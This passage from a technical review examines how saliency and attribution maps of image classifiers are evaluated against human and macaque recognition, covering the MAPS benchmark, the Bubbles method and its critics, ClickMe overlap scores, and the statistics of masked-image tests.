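| Performance on each image, against each other object separately | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

Rajalingham and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the networks from primates when they compared performance object by object, but they could when they compared it image by image. The macaques predicted about 59% of the repeatable variation in human performance across images, and Inception-v3 predicted about 38%. This is good evidence that macaques are a better stand-in for humans than those networks.

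The researchers tried to improve Inception-v3 in several ways, such as sampling the image more densely at the centre, as the retina does, and training on millions of additional computer-generated images. None significantly increased its consistency with humans. Its departures from human performance were also largely the same as those of other networks, with about 70% of the repeatable variance in common. This is a problem for a benchmark that starts with the network closest to primates, because choosing a different network can't remove an error they all share.

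For the two image-level comparisons, Rajalingham and colleagues first subtracted the average for each object. Otherwise two systems could correlate well just because both do worse on guns than on elephants. Only 52% of the variance in human B.I1 came from differences between images of the same object. Muzellec and colleagues describe no such subtraction, so part of the consistency in MAPS may reflect agreement about which objects are hard, and networks already showed that agreement in 2018.

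### Newer networks

Networks have become much more accurate since then, and their behaviour has moved closer to that of primates. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks, including ConvNeXts and vision transformers, and scored them on the same 240 images. Similarity to primate behaviour kept rising with training data and network size, and closely followed accuracy. Their fitted curve approaches a perfect score when extrapolated, but slowly. Its exponent is 0.06, so halving the remaining gap would take roughly 100,000 times as much computation.

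Similarity to neural activity, by contrast, levelled off at a score of about 0.48. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) found a decline. In its large sample, 111 networks matched human accuracy on ImageNet, but among the more accurate networks, those with higher accuracy tended to predict responses in macaque IT cortex less well. A network's answers can therefore become more like a primate's even if its internal activity does not.

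Published rankings of which networks are closest to humans are also less certain than they look. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed a well-known comparison of 52 networks with people on distorted photographs. People still agreed with each other more than any network agreed with them, but every network's 95% confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. On Brain-Score, a public leaderboard for models of the primate visual system, any of the top ten networks could have been second best on error consistency. MAPS uses a different measure, but its choice of ConvNeXt for humans may be similarly uncertain.

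### How much 40 images can show

More answers per image reduce the noise in each value of B.I1, but they can't make up for having few images. With perfect measurements, a correlation over 40 photographs would still depend on which 40 the researchers picked. A standard way to estimate this uncertainty is to convert the correlation to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* images. One then adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors and converts back. For a correlation of 0.56, the intervals are:

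| Number of images | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.30 to 0.74 |
| 160 | 0.44 to 0.66 |
| 240 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| 1,280 | 0.52 to 0.60 |

These intervals are only a guide, because the formula assumes roughly normal data and accuracies bunch up near 1. Muzellec and colleagues report a consistency of 0.56 for one set of masked images, with a standard error of 0.04. With 40 images, the standard error should be nearer 0.11. They say they resampled the images to get their error bars, so the reason for the difference is unclear. By the same formula, the correlation of 0.79 between humans and macaques has an interval of 0.63 to 0.88. The two species clearly resemble each other on these photographs, but 0.79 is only a rough benchmark for other comparisons.

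Easy images cause a separate problem. If people recognise nearly every photograph, their accuracies all lie close to 1 and there is little variation left to predict. Let *u* be the spread of accuracies in an easy set divided by the spread in a more varied one. If the relation between the two systems is a straight line with the same scatter around it, a correlation of *r* in the varied set becomes

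*r*′ = *ru*/√(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

Halving the spread lowers a correlation of 0.60 to 0.35, although neither system has changed. Noise lowers the correlation further. Among photographs with true accuracies between 0.97 and 0.99, the standard error with 108 answers is about as large as the differences between them, so their order is largely due to chance. Correcting for noise can offset its effect but not that of the reduced spread.

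Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per system and an accuracy of about 75%, and no more than 90%, for measuring error consistency. Error consistency is zero whenever one of the two systems makes no mistakes. The trial numbers don't apply directly to B.I1, but the warning about easy images does. ConvNeXt's accuracy on clean photographs is 91%, already slightly above their limit.

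Masking makes recognition harder and can widen the spread of accuracies across images. If people average 95% on images masked using one attribution method and 80% using another, the two methods' consistencies with performance on clean images may differ partly because one set of masked images is harder. A fair comparison should therefore report the average and spread of accuracies alongside each consistency.

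### Comparing two methods on the same images

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without assuming normal data. To compare two attribution methods, A and B, one can proceed as follows:

1. Draw 40 images at random from the 40, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each image drawn, keep its three accuracies together: on the clean version, on the version masked with method A and on the version masked with method B.
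3. Compute the consistency of each method with the clean images, and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

If the interval excludes zero, the data are evidence that one of the methods is better. Drawing the same number of images from each category keeps the ten objects equally represented.

Keeping the three values together matters because an unusual photograph tends to affect both methods in the same way, so much of the error cancels in the difference. Suppose method A has a consistency of 0.56, method B has 0.40, and their masked accuracies correlate at 0.8. The difference is 0.16, and an approximate formula gives a 95% interval of −0.02 to 0.34. If the researchers had tested the methods on separate sets of 40 photographs, the interval would run from about −0.19 to 0.51. Pairing roughly halves the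 width of the interval, but the interval still includes zero, so a difference of 0.16 is inconclusive with 40 images.

Klein and colleagues used the same resampling to test their whole ranking. They re-ranked their 52 networks in each of 10,000 resamples and compared each result with the original order. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks that keep their order minus the share that reverse it, averaged 0.88, so about 94% of pairs kept their order. The broad ranking was therefore stable, though neighbouring networks were often too close to separate.

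Muzellec and colleagues instead compare methods mainly with paired tests across six pixel budgets, treating each budget as one observation. This shows whether one method is ahead at most budgets on the 40 photographs they used. But every budget uses the same photographs, so an unusual selection could favour the same method at all six, and this would count as six pieces of evidence in the test.

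## Finding out directly which parts of an image primates use

Attribution maps come from networks, so they are at best an indirect guide to what people or macaques look for in a photograph. Vision scientists can measure this more directly by hiding random parts of a photograph over many trials and recording when participants fail to recognise it. MAPS uses the resulting human maps as a standard for its own masked images. Researchers can also use them to produce a rival ranking, by comparing attribution maps with human maps pixel by pixel, without showing anyone any more masked images.

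### How Bubbles works

Gosselin and Schyns (2001), in *Bubbles*, introduced the best-known method of this kind to find out which visual information people use when they categorise faces, objects and scenes. It has four steps:

1. Hide a picture except for a number of small round windows, the bubbles, at random positions. Each bubble is clear at its centre and fades out towards its edge along a Gaussian curve.
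2. Ask a participant to identify the picture, and record whether the answer is correct.
3. Repeat this many times with new random positions.
4. For each pixel, add up how visible it was on all trials with a correct answer, and divide by how visible it was on all trials together.

If *W*(*i*) is the visibility of pixel *i* on one trial, from 0 (hidden) to 1 (fully visible), the map is

*B*(*i*) = Σ *W*(*i*) over correct trials / Σ *W*(*i*) over all trials

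Suppose someone recognises a dog on 700 of 1,000 trials. The muzzle is visible on 400 trials, and they answer correctly on 340 of those, so the muzzle scores 0.85. The tail is also visible on 400 trials, and they answer correctly on 280 of those, so the tail scores 0.70. This equals their overall accuracy, so seeing the tail made no difference.

Muzellec and colleagues applied Bubbles to 40 of their photographs. They made 50 random masks for each photograph, with 20 bubbles per mask and a standard deviation of 20 pixels per bubble, which gave 2,000 masked images. They collected 18 answers to each image, or about 36,000 trials, more than eight times as many as they needed to measure accuracy on the clean versions of the same photographs. They then weighted each mask by how accurately people had answered with it and combined each photograph's 50 weighted masks into one map.

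The maps are less certain than one might expect from the number of trials, because the 18 repetitions make the accuracy estimate for each mask more precise but add no new bubble positions. The same 900 trials per photograph could have covered 900 different masks.

Muzellec and colleagues also don't mention the division in step 4, and leaving it out could change the result. Suppose one pixel is visible in 30 of the 50 masks, with an accuracy of 80%, and another is visible in 20 masks, with an accuracy of 90%. The summed accuracies are 24 for the first pixel and 18 for the second. Dividing each sum by the number of masks that show the pixel gives 0.8 and 0.9, which reverses the order. Without the division, pixels near the middle of the picture would also tend to score higher. If the centre of each bubble always lies inside the picture, a pixel on the edge gets about half as much coverage as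 one in the middle.

It is also unclear how much the masks hid. Muzellec and colleagues describe them as revealing only small parts of the image, but on a photograph 224 pixels wide, the size their networks received, 20 bubbles of this size would leave about half the picture visible on average. Either people saw larger photographs than the networks did, or the masks revealed more than the description suggests.

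To check the finished maps, the researchers made new images that kept only the highest-scoring 5, 10, 20, 25, 30, 40 or 50% of pixels, and collected about 10,000 more trials. They compared these images with cut-outs, which showed the whole object without its background. People recognised the cut-outs more accurately, at 0.93 against 0.83 for the Bubbles images. But their accuracy on the cut-outs had a consistency of only 0.38 with their accuracy on the clean photographs, compared with 0.56 for the Bubbles images. (The Bubbles figures are for a pixel budget that Muzellec and colleagues give as 80%. Since that is not one of the seven budgets, the number probably refers to hidden pixels, which would leave 20% visible.)

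Muzellec and colleagues conclude that people rely on particular features, not just the whole object. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Accuracies on the cut-outs are closer to 1, which can lower a correlation without any change in strategy. The difference of 0.18 is also close to the smallest that one could reliably detect with only 40 photographs. Muzellec and colleagues nevertheless treat Bubbles as the standard for network maps, and report that the best network masks reach a similar consistency with far fewer trials.

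### Do fragments change how people look?

A Bubbles map comes from trials in which people see only fragments of an image, so it may not show what they use when they see the whole image. Gosselin and Schyns tested this in a control experiment with faces. Participants saw whole faces, only the parts that Bubbles had picked out, or only the remaining parts. Over a range of display times, they did about as well with the picked-out parts as with whole faces, and much worse with the remaining parts. Gosselin and Schyns concluded that Bubbles had found the parts people use to identify whole faces.

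Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, argued that this does not follow. One technical problem was that the control experiment gave every image the same total contrast, so the picked-out parts had higher contrast when shown alone than within a whole face. People might have done worse, perhaps much worse, if the parts had kept the contrast they had within a whole face.

The other problem would remain even with perfectly matched images, because people can be equally accurate while using different strategies. Suppose people can recognise a dog from its muzzle, ears or paws, but normally use only the muzzle. When a mask hides the muzzle, they use whatever else is visible, so over many masks Bubbles would highlight the ears and paws as well. An image showing all three parts would be about as easy to recognise as the whole photograph, but it would be misleading about which parts people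 normally use.

Murray and Gold tested this with Kanizsa squares, which consist of four notched discs. When the notches face inwards, people see the edges of a square running between the discs, although nothing is drawn there. Rotating the discs slightly makes the square look fat or thin, and participants had to say which. In an earlier experiment, Gold and colleagues had shown the whole figure with random visual noise added and found that people relied on one or two complete vertical sides, including the illusory part. When the notches all faced the same way and no square appeared, people relied on the edges of a single disc.

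With Bubbles, participants saw the same figures through windows much smaller than a disc. Murray and Gold expected these fragments to weaken the illusion and push people towards using whichever disc was visible. They report that the method drastically changed people's strategies. Their experiment had only three participants and used artificial figures chosen because their parts work together. It therefore shows that Bubbles can change a strategy, but not how often this happens with photographs of ordinary objects.

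Their second objection is mathematical, and concerns an observer who adds up evidence in a simple way. The observer has a template *T*, which gives every pixel a weight, and has to decide which of two pictures, *X* or *Y*, is on the screen. They multiply each pixel of the image by its weight, add up the products together with some random internal noise, and answer "X" if the total is high enough. An older method called reverse correlation keeps the whole picture visible, adds random noise to it, and relates the noise at each pixel to the answers. Murray and Gold show that for this observer it recovers *T* itself, up to a scaling factor. The expected Bubbles map is instead

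*u* + *v* · *b* ∗ *b* ∗ (*T* × (*X* − *Y*))

where *u* and *v* are constants, *b* is the shape of one bubble, and ∗ stands for blurring. The multiplication by *X* − *Y* means that a pixel can appear in the map only if the two pictures differ there. If an observer gives some weight to a patch of sky that is identical in both pictures, reverse correlation reveals this mistake and Bubbles doesn't. The map is also blurred twice. Two blurs with a standard deviation of 20 pixels, as in MAPS, are equivalent to one of about 28 pixels, so finer details would be lost.

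Gosselin and Schyns had already argued in 2002 that the two methods are complementary. They said that reverse correlation finds what an observer looks for, whether or not it helps, while Bubbles finds only the part that leads to correct answers. If so, it is not a defect that Bubbles misses the patch of sky. They rejected the criticisms in a published reply. Murray and Gold answered in *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns* (2004) that their own concerns remained, and that reverse correlation was still generally preferable until it became clearer what Bubbles measures.

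The mathematical objection is the less serious of the two for a benchmark like MAPS. It is based on an observer who chooses between two fixed pictures by adding up weighted pixels. MAPS participants see a photograph with no fixed alternative and must recognise a kind of object they have seen in many forms, and adding up weighted pixels is a poor model of how people do this.

The objection about fragments is harder to dismiss, and it applies to every experiment on masked images, including those that use network maps. MAPS partly addresses it by comparing accuracy image by image, whereas the 2001 control experiment compared only averages. If masking made people switch to other features, the photographs they found difficult would probably change too, and consistency would fall. But some consistency would remain even if people changed strategy completely, because some photographs, such as one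 of a tiny, distant bird, are hard whichever features people use.

### Bubbles in other animals

All 36,000 Bubbles trials in MAPS came from people. For *Discrimination Strategies of Humans and Rhesus Monkeys for Complex Visual Displays* (2006), Nielsen, Logothetis and Rainer trained both humans and rhesus macaques to tell apart small sets of natural images. The monkeys relied on small patches and ignored most of each picture, while people could use information from much larger areas.

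The correlation of 0.79 between human and macaque accuracies in MAPS calls for caution, because two species could find the same photographs difficult while using different parts of them. However, an animal that sees the same few pictures repeatedly can learn one informative patch in each. The MAPS macaques had trained on other photographs of the same kinds of object, so memorised patches would have been of little use to them. A Bubbles experiment with these animals on the 40 photographs would show more directly whether they use the same parts as humans, although it would be expensive.

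The method also works with more distant species. Gibson, Wasserman and colleagues (2005) used it with pigeons and found that the birds relied on some of the same features as people in the 2001 study. Since pigeons and people have very different visual systems, some of this overlap probably comes from the pictures. If only one part of a picture distinguishes it from the alternatives, any successful observer has to use that part. Overlap between a person and a network may come from the pictures for the same reason.

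### Ranking methods by overlap with human maps

Researchers can rank attribution methods by how closely their maps of a photograph resemble a human map of it. The largest such comparison is *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity* (Langlois, Zhao and colleagues, 2021). It used only 25 images but six human maps of each, three from new experiments and three from existing recordings of eye movements.

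| Measure | Task | Participants | Correlation with the shared component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch ratings | Rate how recognisable or informative a small circular patch is | 225 | 0.75 |
| Change sensitivity | Decide whether a red dot on the image has moved slightly | 1,575 | 0.74 |
| Spatial memory | Put a dot back where it was; the next person starts from that answer | 2,250 | 0.42 |
| Eye movements | View the image freely, search for an object, or look for what stands out | 20 to 38 per task | 0.73 to 0.81 |

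Of the study's 7,810 new participants, 4,050 took part in these experiments, 3,600 in a later test with masked images, and 160 wrote labels for that test.

The six maps of an image often differed. Correlations between measures ranged from 0.14 (spatial memory and one type of eye movement) to 0.86 (two types of eye movement). Langlois and colleagues therefore used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the six maps that captures as much of their variation as possible. This shared component accounted for 53.3% of the variation. They gave each eye-movement map less weight so that three very similar measures would not dominate.

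They then computed maps for ten ordinary networks with six attribution methods. Three were versions of guided backpropagation, and the other three, Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and CAMERAS, were class activation methods. They also included four networks with built-in attention modules, which learn during training to produce their own maps.

Some of these maps are speckled and others are smooth, so a direct comparison would depend heavily on texture. To prevent this, Langlois and colleagues blurred the maps before comparing them. For each combination of network and method, they tried a range of blur widths and kept the one with the highest average correlation with the human maps. The highest correlation was 0.71, between the shared component and the maps from AlexNet with guided backpropagation averaged over noisy copies of the image. The same maps correlated less well with the six separate measures,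 at 0.36 to 0.65.

The guided backpropagation methods averaged 0.51, the built-in attention modules 0.38, and the class activation methods 0.27. The type of method explained 35.9% of the variance in how well the maps matched the human ones, compared with 25.3% for the network's architecture and 1.5% for the photographs it was trained on. MAPS also found that the choice of method has a large effect on a map. Surprisingly, AlexNet, the oldest and one of the simplest of these networks, came first.

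### What the overlap scores reward

Langlois and colleagues fitted the blur separately for each method, which could have inflated the scores. To check, they fitted it on 12 of the images and tested it on the other 13. For the best combination, the average correlation was 0.711 on the first group and 0.710 on the second, so overfitting was negligible.

Another problem is that blurring can greatly improve a poor map. Suppose an attribution map is the human pattern plus independent noise at every pixel, with nine times the pattern's variance. Its correlation with the human map is then 1/√10, or 0.32. Replacing each pixel with the average of the 5 × 5 square around it divides the noise variance by 25. If the human pattern changes little over five pixels, the correlation rises to 1/√1.36, or 0.86. The blurred map might deserve a high rank, but someone who used the original map to choose the top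 5% of pixels would mostly get noise. We therefore can't use a ranking of optimally blurred maps to judge masked images made from unblurred ones.

A map can also score well on overlap by marking what is visually prominent in the image, regardless of the network. Langlois and colleagues included two older models of human attention that contain no trained classifier. One marks regions that differ from their surroundings, and the other marks regions enclosed by a boundary. The researchers report that the network maps predicted the human maps just as well as these models did. They present this as a success for the networks, but it also means that a procedure with no access to the network's decision can score about as highly as an attribution method.

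This is especially relevant to guided backpropagation, which depends little on the network's weights. It may have done well partly because it highlights edges and contrast that attract people's eyes. The network must have had some influence, because architecture explained a quarter of the variance, but the correlations alone cannot show how much of the result came from the network and how much from these image features.

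The human tasks also affect what counts as a good map. Of the six measures, only the patch ratings concern how recognisable a part of the image is. Someone who notices a dot has moved relative to a window frame is using the frame as a landmark, but may not need it to recognise the house. Bubbles ties its scores much more closely to correct recognition.

### Testing the same maps on people

Besides measuring overlap, Langlois and colleagues made masked images by applying three attribution methods to AlexNet. They chose smoothed guided backpropagation, which had matched the human maps best, and Score-CAM and Grad-CAM, which had matched them much less well. They converted the images to greyscale, kept half of the area visible, and multiplied the brightness of each visible pixel by its score on the blurred attribution map.

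Each of the 3,600 participants saw ten masked images, for 200 milliseconds at a time, and chose the best description of each from a list. Half of the images had their own map as a mask. The other half had a rotated map from a different image, which the researchers had checked for low correlation with the correct map.

People recognised images better with the correct map than with the wrong one for all three methods (p < 0.001 for guided backpropagation and Score-CAM, p < 0.05 for Grad-CAM). They also did better with correct maps from guided backpropagation than with correct maps from either of the other two methods (p < 0.001). The measure of recognition was *d*′, which corrects for response bias.

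The method that ranked first on overlap also ranked first in the human recognition test, which supports the idea that overlap can help screen methods. But the test covered three methods on one network, and its design favours some maps over others. Every map revealed the same area, but brightness depended on the scores, so a map with a few high peaks would leave much of that area dark. A map from another image is also a weak baseline, since almost any map that finds the main object will beat it. Masks made from an edge detector or an outline of the object would have been a harder test.

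The researchers also reversed the experiment by masking images with the human maps and giving them to the networks. They measured how highly each network now ranked its original first choice. For all six human measures and the shared component, networks did better when the map belonged to the image. People and networks can therefore each use regions that the other's maps select. For the reasons Murray and Gold gave about Bubbles, this does not show that they normally rely on the same regions.

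### Maps from mouse clicks

Twenty-five images are few for comparing networks that distinguish a thousand categories. For the ClickMe dataset, described in *Learning What and Where to Attend* (2018), Linsley and colleagues asked people to click on the parts of ImageNet photographs that they found informative for recognising the object. Many people's clicks were combined into a map for each photograph. Using these maps to guide a network's training improved its performance and made its features more human-like.

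*Harmonizing the Object Recognition Strategies of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (Fel et al., 2022) provided a standard way to score attribution maps against these clicks. The score is the Spearman correlation between a network's maps and human maps, divided by the correlation between different people's maps. Spearman correlation compares how the maps rank the pixels and ignores the size of the pixels' scores. If the two correlations are 0.3 and 0.6, the score is 0.5. A score of 1 means that the network's maps match human maps as well as people's maps match each other.

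Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, used this score to study how training affects a network's maps. An ordinary classifier learns only to tell categories apart, which they call discriminative training. In generative training, a network learns which images are likely to occur at all. The researchers trained otherwise identical networks on different mixtures of the two, by maximising

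α · *c* · *L*(generative) + (1 − α) · *L*(discriminative)

Each *L* measures success at one of the goals, and *c* rescales the generative part so that both parts have a comparable influence on training. The network is purely discriminative when α is 0 and purely generative when α is 1.

The maps agreed best with human clicks at an α of 0.3. The purely discriminative network's maps were diffuse and fragmented. At 0.3, the maps concentrated on parts of the object that people had also marked, and with more generative training they became less focused. The architecture and data stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the training objective affects the overlap score.

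Chang Ortega and colleagues also compared the networks with people in five other ways, and the best mixture depended on the test. For ImageNet networks classifying distorted photographs, agreement with human errors was highest at an α of around 0.5 to 0.6, so the network with the most human-like maps was not the one with the most human-like errors. The researchers suggest that discriminative training does better on the click test because people mark what separates one category from another, but they acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

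ClickMe takes less work to use than Bubbles because its maps already exist for photographs that most networks can classify. Its main weakness is that clicks record what people consider informative, which may not be what they use to recognise an object. Someone might click on a zebra's stripes because they are the obvious choice, but recognise the animal from its outline when it appears for 100 milliseconds. A click map and a Bubbles map of the same photograph could therefore differ, and an attribution method could match one well and the other badly.

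### How the reference and the metric change the ranking

Even when researchers agree on a human reference, they can measure overlap with it in many ways. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, 2026) examined how much these choices matter. It did not measure human behaviour, but used annotations of where an object or an abnormality is. It derived four references from each annotation: the full region, its boundary, a rectangle around it, and a single point inside it.

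Four main metrics measure how well a map matches the reference. The first is the area the two share, divided by the total area that either covers. The others are whether the map's peak falls inside the reference, what share of the map's score lies inside it, and how far apart the two are. Each metric has a soft version, which uses all the scores in the map, and a hard version, which keeps only the map's top pixels and treats them equally.

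The table gives each method's average score on the four metrics for some of these combinations. Higher scores are better, and zero is average because scores are standardised across methods. The hard version keeps the top 10% of pixels. Guided Grad-CAM combines a Grad-CAM map with guided backpropagation.

| Method | Drawn shapes, boundary, soft | Drawn shapes, point, soft | Brain scans, region, soft | Brain scans, region, hard |
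|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.69 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 1.21 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.93 | −0.39 | 1.23 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.75 | 0.77 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| Vanilla gradient | −0.98 | −0.85 | −0.54 | −0.64 |

For the drawn shapes, changing the reference from a boundary to a point moves Guided Grad-CAM from first place to third and puts integrated gradients first, even though the network, images and maps stay the same. For the brain scans, switching from soft to hard metrics with the same reference puts Grad-CAM ahead of Guided Grad-CAM. Switching metrics made a larger difference for three-dimensional shapes with a boundary as the reference, where integrated gradients scored 1.40 with soft metrics, the best of the four methods, and −0.80 with hard metrics, the worst.

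Karagoz and colleagues recommend using several metrics and reporting how the results change with the threshold. They also warn that a high score does not mean a map is faithful or useful. Human maps involve the same choices, since an experimenter can turn clicks into points or blur them into regions, and the width of the blur may favour one attribution method over another. This may partly explain why class activation methods did badly in the comparison by Langlois and colleagues, although Grad-CAM did very well on ResNet-50 in the Pointing Game.

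Testing people on masked images avoids having to decide whether the correct answer is a region, a boundary or a point, because the test measures whether people recognise the object. It still requires choosing how many of each map's top pixels to keep, and that choice could change the ranking of the methods.

### Overlap or behaviour

The main advantage of map overlap is that, once the human maps exist, a new attribution method can be scored with some computation and no new participants. Testing with masked images requires new trials for every method. With 40 photographs, 36 answers per image and six pixel budgets, one method on one network takes 8,640 trials. All 132 pairs of networks and methods in MAPS would take about 1.1 million.

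Masked images test whether the selected pixels are enough for people to recognise the object, which overlap can only suggest. The cut-outs in MAPS, which evenly fill the outline of the object, would score very well against a reference made from that outline. They also led to high accuracy when used as masks, but they predicted relatively poorly which of the clean photographs people found difficult. Behavioural validity requires a map to predict that difficulty.

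Overlap scores are harder to interpret when objects sit near the centre of the photograph. In the Pointing Game, even a randomly chosen pixel usually falls inside the object's rectangle, and a smooth blob in the middle of every photograph would probably score higher. One remedy is to score such a blob, an edge detector and an attention model that uses no classifier alongside the attribution methods, and count only the improvement over the best of these baselines. Shuffling the human maps between photographs would provide another baseline, because it preserves people's general preference for the centre but removes the link between each map and its photograph.

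The two approaches can also be combined. Researchers could first compare each method's maps with several kinds of human map, using several overlap metrics, and keep the few methods that do well on most of these comparisons. They could then test participants on masked images from those few, along with one or two low-scoring methods to check the selection. The test by Langlois and colleagues had roughly this form, although it used 25 images and only one network.

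## Making images that keep only the pixels a map ranks highest

An explanation-masked image (EMI) is a photograph in which only the pixels with the highest scores on an attribution map stay visible. Muzellec and colleagues make EMIs in four steps:

1. Take the absolute value of every score.
2. Rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1, separately for the red, green and blue channels.
3. Find the cutoff that separates the top *p*% from the rest, and keep the pixels above it. The pixel budget *p* takes twelve values: 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 and 50.
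4. Replace all other pixels with a uniform grey.

The table shows these steps on a one-channel, 4×4-pixel image. Squares mark visible pixels and dots mark grey ones.

| Row | Original scores | Absolute and rescaled | Budget of 25% | Budget of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, −0.3, 0.2, 0.0 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.10, 0.00 | · · · · | · · · · |
| 2 | −0.5, 1.8, −1.2, 0.4 | 0.25, 0.90, 0.60, 0.20 | · ■ ■ · | ■ ■ ■ · |
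| 3 | 0.9, 1.4, 2.0, −0.6 | 0.45, 0.70, 1.00, 0.30 | · ■ ■ · | ■ ■ ■ ■ |
| 4 | 0.1, 0.8, −0.3, 0.2 | 0.05, 0.40, 0.15, 0.10 | · · · · | · ■ · · |

At a 25% budget, the four visible pixels form a square in the middle. One of them has an original score of −1.2, and without step 1 the pixel at the start of row 3, with a score of 0.9, would take its place. Doubling the budget keeps these four pixels and adds four more. In a 224 × 224 photograph, a 1% budget is about 500 pixels and a 50% budget is about 25,000.

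With three channels, the number of visible pixels is less certain, because Muzellec and colleagues don't say what happens when only a pixel's red score is above the cutoff. If one high score is enough to keep the whole pixel, the top 5% of scores would reveal 5% of the pixels when the same pixels rank high in all three channels, but 15% when each channel ranks a different set of pixels high. Occlusion usually covers all three channels at once and gives them the same score, while gradients differ between channels. Two methods that each keep the top 5% of scores could therefore show people quite different amounts of the photograph. Anyone repeating the experiment should count the visible pixels and adjust each method's cutoff until the counts match.

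Al-Ghetaa first used EMIs to test whether two methods' maps of the same photograph were more alike than maps of different photographs. On average, this was true for 68% of photographs with the raw maps and 99% with EMIs at a budget of 50%. Al-Ghetaa takes the higher figure as a sign that EMIs make explanations clearer, but it may reveal little about the maps. Two EMIs of one photograph are identical wherever both masks leave it visible, and even two random masks would both leave about a quarter of the picture visible.

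### The reverse mask

The 2024 work also used negative EMIs, which grey out the top pixels and keep the rest. In the small image, a negative EMI at 25% would hide the central square and show the other twelve pixels. A positive EMI tests whether the top pixels are sufficient for recognition, and a negative EMI tests whether they are necessary. For example, if people can recognise a dog from either its muzzle or its ears, the muzzle is sufficient but not necessary.

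Alghetaa and colleagues tested positive and negative EMIs on networks to see whether behaviour on masked images could recover how similar two networks' maps were. Positive EMIs recovered the order of the attribution methods with a correlation of about 0.7. Negative EMIs gave lower correlations, so the researchers showed people only positive ones.

The correlations are probably lower because most objects remain recognisable when a photograph loses only its top 5% of pixels, whichever method chose them. That leaves little variation to correlate. This was a practical reason to drop negative EMIs, but without them nobody tested whether people need the selected pixels. Muzellec and colleagues describe their method as a test of "sufficiency and necessity", yet they report only positive EMIs.

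### The expected accuracy curve

If a map ranks pixels well, accuracy should barely change at first as the pixel budget shrinks and the lowest-ranked pixels are greyed out. Accuracy should then drop once the mask starts to hide informative pixels, eventually reaching the guessing level of 0.5. Muzellec and colleagues report this pattern for many combinations of network and attribution method.

If accuracy falls as soon as masking begins, some of the pixels the map ranked low were useful. The map may be poor, or the useful information may be spread across the whole picture. The grey areas could also disrupt recognition by themselves.

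If accuracy stays high as the budget shrinks, even the smallest budget may show enough of the object to identify it, or something other than the visible pixels, such as the outline of the mask, may reveal what it is. Testing smaller budgets would help distinguish these explanations. Accuracy near 0.5 at every budget means that the images were always unrecognisable.

This range of budgets improves on the earlier human experiment, which used only 15%. Al-Ghetaa chose that figure by looking at the masked images and picking a cutoff that seemed to preserve enough context, so the design of the recognition test depended partly on one person's judgment of what was recognisable.

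Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the plateau and fall reflect the content of the maps "rather than generic pixel loss". The shape of the curve can't establish this, because a random mask can also produce a plateau. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed random pixels from photographs of birds and retrained a ResNet-50 to name the species. Its accuracy was 0.76 with 10% of the pixels removed, 0.68 with 70% and 0.62 with 90%. A network that wasn't retrained would probably fail sooner, but the result shows why the curve for an attribution map should be compared with one for random masks.

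Memory could also lengthen the plateau. Muzellec and colleagues report 8,640 EMI trials with 56 participants, or about 154 trials per person, but they used only 40 photographs. Each person must have seen each photograph about four times on average, presumably in different masked versions. Someone who has seen half of a dog photograph may later recognise it from a few pixels of its red collar, which would raise accuracy at small budgets. Showing each person only one version of each photograph would prevent this, but the same number of trials would then require at least 216 people.

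### When the outline gives the object away

If the visible pixels fill the shape of an elephant, people can recognise it from the trunk and legs, whatever is inside the outline. This raises accuracy on the EMIs and overstates how informative the map's top-ranked pixels are. It can also raise consistency if objects with a clear outline are the easiest to recognise in the clean photographs.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analysed this problem for networks. Let *C* be the category, *M* the mask and *x*′ the masked image. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Then

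*I*(*x*′; *C*) = *I*(*x*′; *C* | *M*) + *I*(*M*; *C*) − *I*(*M*; *C* | *x*′)

The left side is all the information the masked image gives about the category. The first term on the right is what the visible pixels add once the mask is known. The second term is the information the mask gives by itself. The third subtracts any of the mask's information about the category that the masked image does not reveal. If the missing pixels are filled with a uniform color that occurs nowhere else in the photograph, the masked image shows exactly which pixels are missing, so the third term is zero and the left side includes all of the mask's information about the category.

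Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right, and the map correctly marks the object's side. The position of the mask then gives the answer, even if the visible pixels are blank.

Rong and colleagues mainly analyse tests that remove the top pixels and retrain the network. In those tests, the leak keeps accuracy high when it should fall, so a good map looks bad. An EMI keeps the top pixels, so the same leak makes the map look good. A network must be trained on masked images to make full use of the leak, and the networks in MAPS were not. People already know the outline of an elephant, so the leak probably raises human accuracy more than network accuracy.

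One control, which Muzellec and colleagues do not report, is to shuffle each EMI's visible pixels among themselves and leave the grey area alone. This preserves the outline and colours but destroys details such as eyes and fur. If people still chose correctly on 70% of trials, the outline and colours alone would account for a good part of their success. Researchers could then calculate how well accuracy on the intact EMIs predicts accuracy on the clean photographs after controlling for accuracy on the scrambled EMIs.

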